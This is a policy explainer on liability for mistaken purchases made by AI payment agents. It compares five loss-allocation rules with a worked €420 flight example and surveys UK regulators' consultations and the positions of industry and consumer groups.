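The table compares five rules that lawmakers or payment networks could adopt. "Pays first" means who compensates the user.

| Rule | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Evidence needed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider liability | Provider | Provider, which may raise its fees | The request and the final order | The provider prevents errors; users may check less |
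| Bank refund with recovery | Bank | Provider, if the bank can prove the error and collect | The same records, which the bank must obtain | Banks favour reliable agents and may block others |
| Shared loss | Provider | Provider and user, in set shares | Proof of an error, but not of who was more careless | Both keep a reason to prevent errors |
| Compulsory insurance or escrow | Insurer, or whoever holds the escrowed money | Providers and users through premiums, or the provider through lost fees and collateral | An agreed definition of failure and a record of the result | Insurers charge unreliable providers more |
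| User duty of care based on the screen | Provider, unless it proves that the approval was clear | User after a clear approval, provider after a poor one | What the screen showed and how long the user had | Providers make errors easier to spot |

If the provider were fully liable in the invented example, it would pay €50,000 for the fix and then €250,000 in compensation, or 30 cents per purchase. It could recover that by charging every user a small fee, so nobody would lose €420. But users would have less reason to read the screen. Ashfords warns that blaming the provider for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic, and that making the user bear the cost of every technically permitted payment would make agents hard to trust.

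Lawmakers would also have to define an error. Pinsent Masons suggests a two-stage test that asks what the user originally authorised and then whether each transaction stayed within those limits. The company deploying the AI might take some responsibility for the second stage. The test works well for a standing instruction with a €400 cap. But when the user approves the exact transaction, the provider could argue that the user widened the agent's authority by accepting the wrong week.

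**The bank could refund the user and then recover the money from the agent's provider.** Users already know how to complain to a bank, and regulators already supervise how banks handle complaints. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many people to ask their bank for compensation when an agent fails, whatever the law says. The main weakness is that the bank may not recover the money. Freshfields suggests that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract, but a bank may have no contract with the provider of an agent that its customer chose. If the provider is insolvent or refuses to release its records, the bank could lose the whole €420.

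A bank that could be made to bear the loss might block unfamiliar agents, as JPMorgan has begun to do with agents that use customers' card details. That would prevent some errors but also favour large providers that can negotiate with banks.

The user and the provider could share the loss, most simply through a fixed excess. If the user bore the first €50 of any loss, the provider would pay €370 towards a wrong ticket costing €420 and nothing towards €15 of return postage. This would keep trivial disputes out of the system and give users some reason to check. Under a percentage split, a user who bore 20% would lose €84 on the ticket but only €3 on the postage. Either rule is cheaper to run than investigating fault case by case, but it treats a user who was shown the right dates in large type the same as one who had to search for them.

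**Compulsory insurance or escrow.** *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called the Agentic Risk Standard that combines escrow with insurance. The user and the provider first sign an agreement that sets out the task and how to judge whether the agent has completed it. A third party then holds the provider's fee in escrow until the result passes that check.

Holding the fee in escrow helps little in the flight case, because returning a €5 booking fee leaves a €420 loss. For tasks in which the agent handles the user's own money, Hua and colleagues therefore add an underwriter, which takes on the risk for a premium. The underwriter can require the provider to put up collateral, and must reimburse the user if a covered failure occurs. If the provider had put up €100 and the underwriter paid the user €420, the underwriter would lose €320.

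The basic premium equals the expected loss, and the underwriter adds a margin for costs and profit. With one error in 200 purchases, as in the invented example, the expected loss on a €420 ticket is:

0.005 × €420 = €2.10

A provider that halved its error rate would reduce this to €1.05, so insurance can reward prevention even when the user doesn't know which agents are reliable.

The cover in this proposal is optional, so a law would have to make it compulsory to protect everyone. The cover's effects are also uncertain, because Hua and colleagues tested it only in a simulation. Some of the team work for t54.ai, which hosts the standard's software, and for Virtuals ACP, which has its own agent payment workflow. Both firms could benefit if the standard is adopted. American Express's promised protection is closer to voluntary insurance.

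Lawmakers could base the user's duty of care on the approval screen, so that the user's share of the loss depends on how the provider presented the transaction. A user who had plenty of time to compare the request and the order on one screen would bear the loss. The provider would bear it if the dates were behind a link. If the screen accurately showed the dates being booked but not the original request, as in the flight case, lawmakers could require the user and provider to share the loss.

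This rule suits exact approval better than the other four because it rewards the provider for designing a check that people can carry out. But it also requires the most evidence, since the provider would have to keep a copy of each approval screen and a record of how long it was visible. Providers might also put warnings on every purchase, which would teach users to ignore them.

### What the UK Treasury asked

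The UK government has started to consider these questions but has not chosen an answer. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledges that the Payment Services Regulations may not fully support AI agents.

Question 15 asks how the regulations need to adapt. It gives three examples of provisions that might need updating:

- authentication of payments
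- consent to payments
- liability for *unauthorised* payment transactions

The last example doesn't cover the flight and appliance cases, in which the user authorised the payment. The question is open-ended, so respondents could still propose a refund for mistakes the user approved. But the Treasury could update all three sets of provisions without helping the user who has the wrong ticket.

The government has already committed to begin revoking the current rules on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can replace them with rules that focus more on outcomes. The consultation asks which other requirements should move from legislation to the FCA. The government may keep important consumer rights in legislation, possibly including the right to a refund.

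The Treasury separately plans a new right of access for variable recurring payments, which could help agents make bank payments. A bank might have to let a payment firm lodge a customer's mandate for a series of payments. That would make standing instructions easier to set up, but it wouldn't settle who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden listed liability for "erroneous or fraudulent transactions" among the biggest issues. She also thought it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does.

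The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association, a trade body, expected the government to respond in the last quarter of 2026. On 2 December, RUSI still described payments by agents as a regulatory grey area.

The FCA has moved faster. In October it announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

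*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA told firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities that could create. The FCA also warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. It plans a "policy sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. For now, its guidance gives users no new right to a refund.

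### What industry and consumer groups want

The Consumer Bankers Association prefers to start with private rules. In a January 2026 paper, it suggests network rules that would bind developers, sellers, marketplaces and banks, as card-network rules already bind banks and sellers. The association stresses in a press release that the paper does not call for immediate new regulation.

Financial institutions with more than $10 billion in assets make up 83% of the association's members. These banks would benefit if developers shared the cost of mistakes. They also earn fees when customers use their cards, so they have a reason to warn about the weaker protections of rival payment systems. The warning may still be right, since cryptocurrency payments can lack any chargeback.

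Participants at the association's 2025 symposium raised several other options, including having states license AI providers and require surety bonds, which would pay consumers if a provider failed to. This is close to compulsory insurance. But according to the paper, a company may need two years and $1 million to obtain money-transmission licences in 49 states, which would deter small providers.

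Another option is a dispute process like the one in American credit reporting, where consumers can dispute an entry and the companies involved must investigate. A user with the wrong ticket could demand the data behind the agent's choice, including the request for the second week. That would solve much of the evidence problem, but someone would still have to decide who pays. The participants also discussed a ban on kickbacks from sellers, a standards body that certifies agents, and new legislation, though only a small minority supported legislation.

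The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES), an industry group, also wants companies to take the lead. In May 2026 it published a paper on liability with FS Vector, a consulting firm and one of its major sponsors. The paper concludes that existing payments law is largely workable and that industry can help fill the gaps. It proposes that industry verify that an agent acts for the user, define what the user has authorised, and agree on responsibilities when something goes wrong.

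Meta joined the coalition to present the paper at a webinar in June. According to the event page, FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), the webinar would discuss how the industry could "get ahead of fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention". Meta develops AI assistants and could become an agent provider, so it has an interest in avoiding strict liability for agents' mistakes. FS Vector advises financial companies on regulation and could sell them help with any new standard.

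The coalition takes its ideas from the law of human agents. If the industry adopted the rule that binds customers to their agents' purchases but not the agent's duties of loyalty and care, the user would have to pay for the ticket and gain no claim against the provider.

Firms may also take a long time to agree on industry standards. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that participants thought open banking, which lets customers share bank data with other firms, had stalled partly because standards were fragmented and institutions were reluctant to share their systems. They saw similar problems with agent payments.

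Some bank lobbyists would involve lawmakers sooner. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another American bank group, told a congressional hearing that regulators and Congress should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it had no authority to make, according to *AI agents raise new questions around liability*, from Rep. Foster's office. Her answer, like the Treasury's question, concerns unauthorised payments. Banks have an interest in not having to refund those that technology companies cause.

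Consumer groups start from what the agent owes its user. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles for financial products that use AI. One, the duty of loyalty, requires the product to put the consumer's financial interest ahead of the company's revenue. Others require that the consumer stay in control and that someone be responsible when a decision is wrong.

Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for consumers, wants companies to build to its standard and plans to assess products against it. Its influence would grow if companies adopted the standard. In its survey of more than 4,000 American adults, only about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee. That supports its case for stronger protection, though the survey measured comfort with agents, not views on who should pay for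 their mistakes.

The standard is voluntary, and its nine principles don't include a refund rule. A provider that followed the principles would have good reason to compare the flight with the request before asking for approval. If the agent still bought the wrong ticket, the user couldn't tell from "someone is responsible" whether to send the €420 claim to the provider or the bank.
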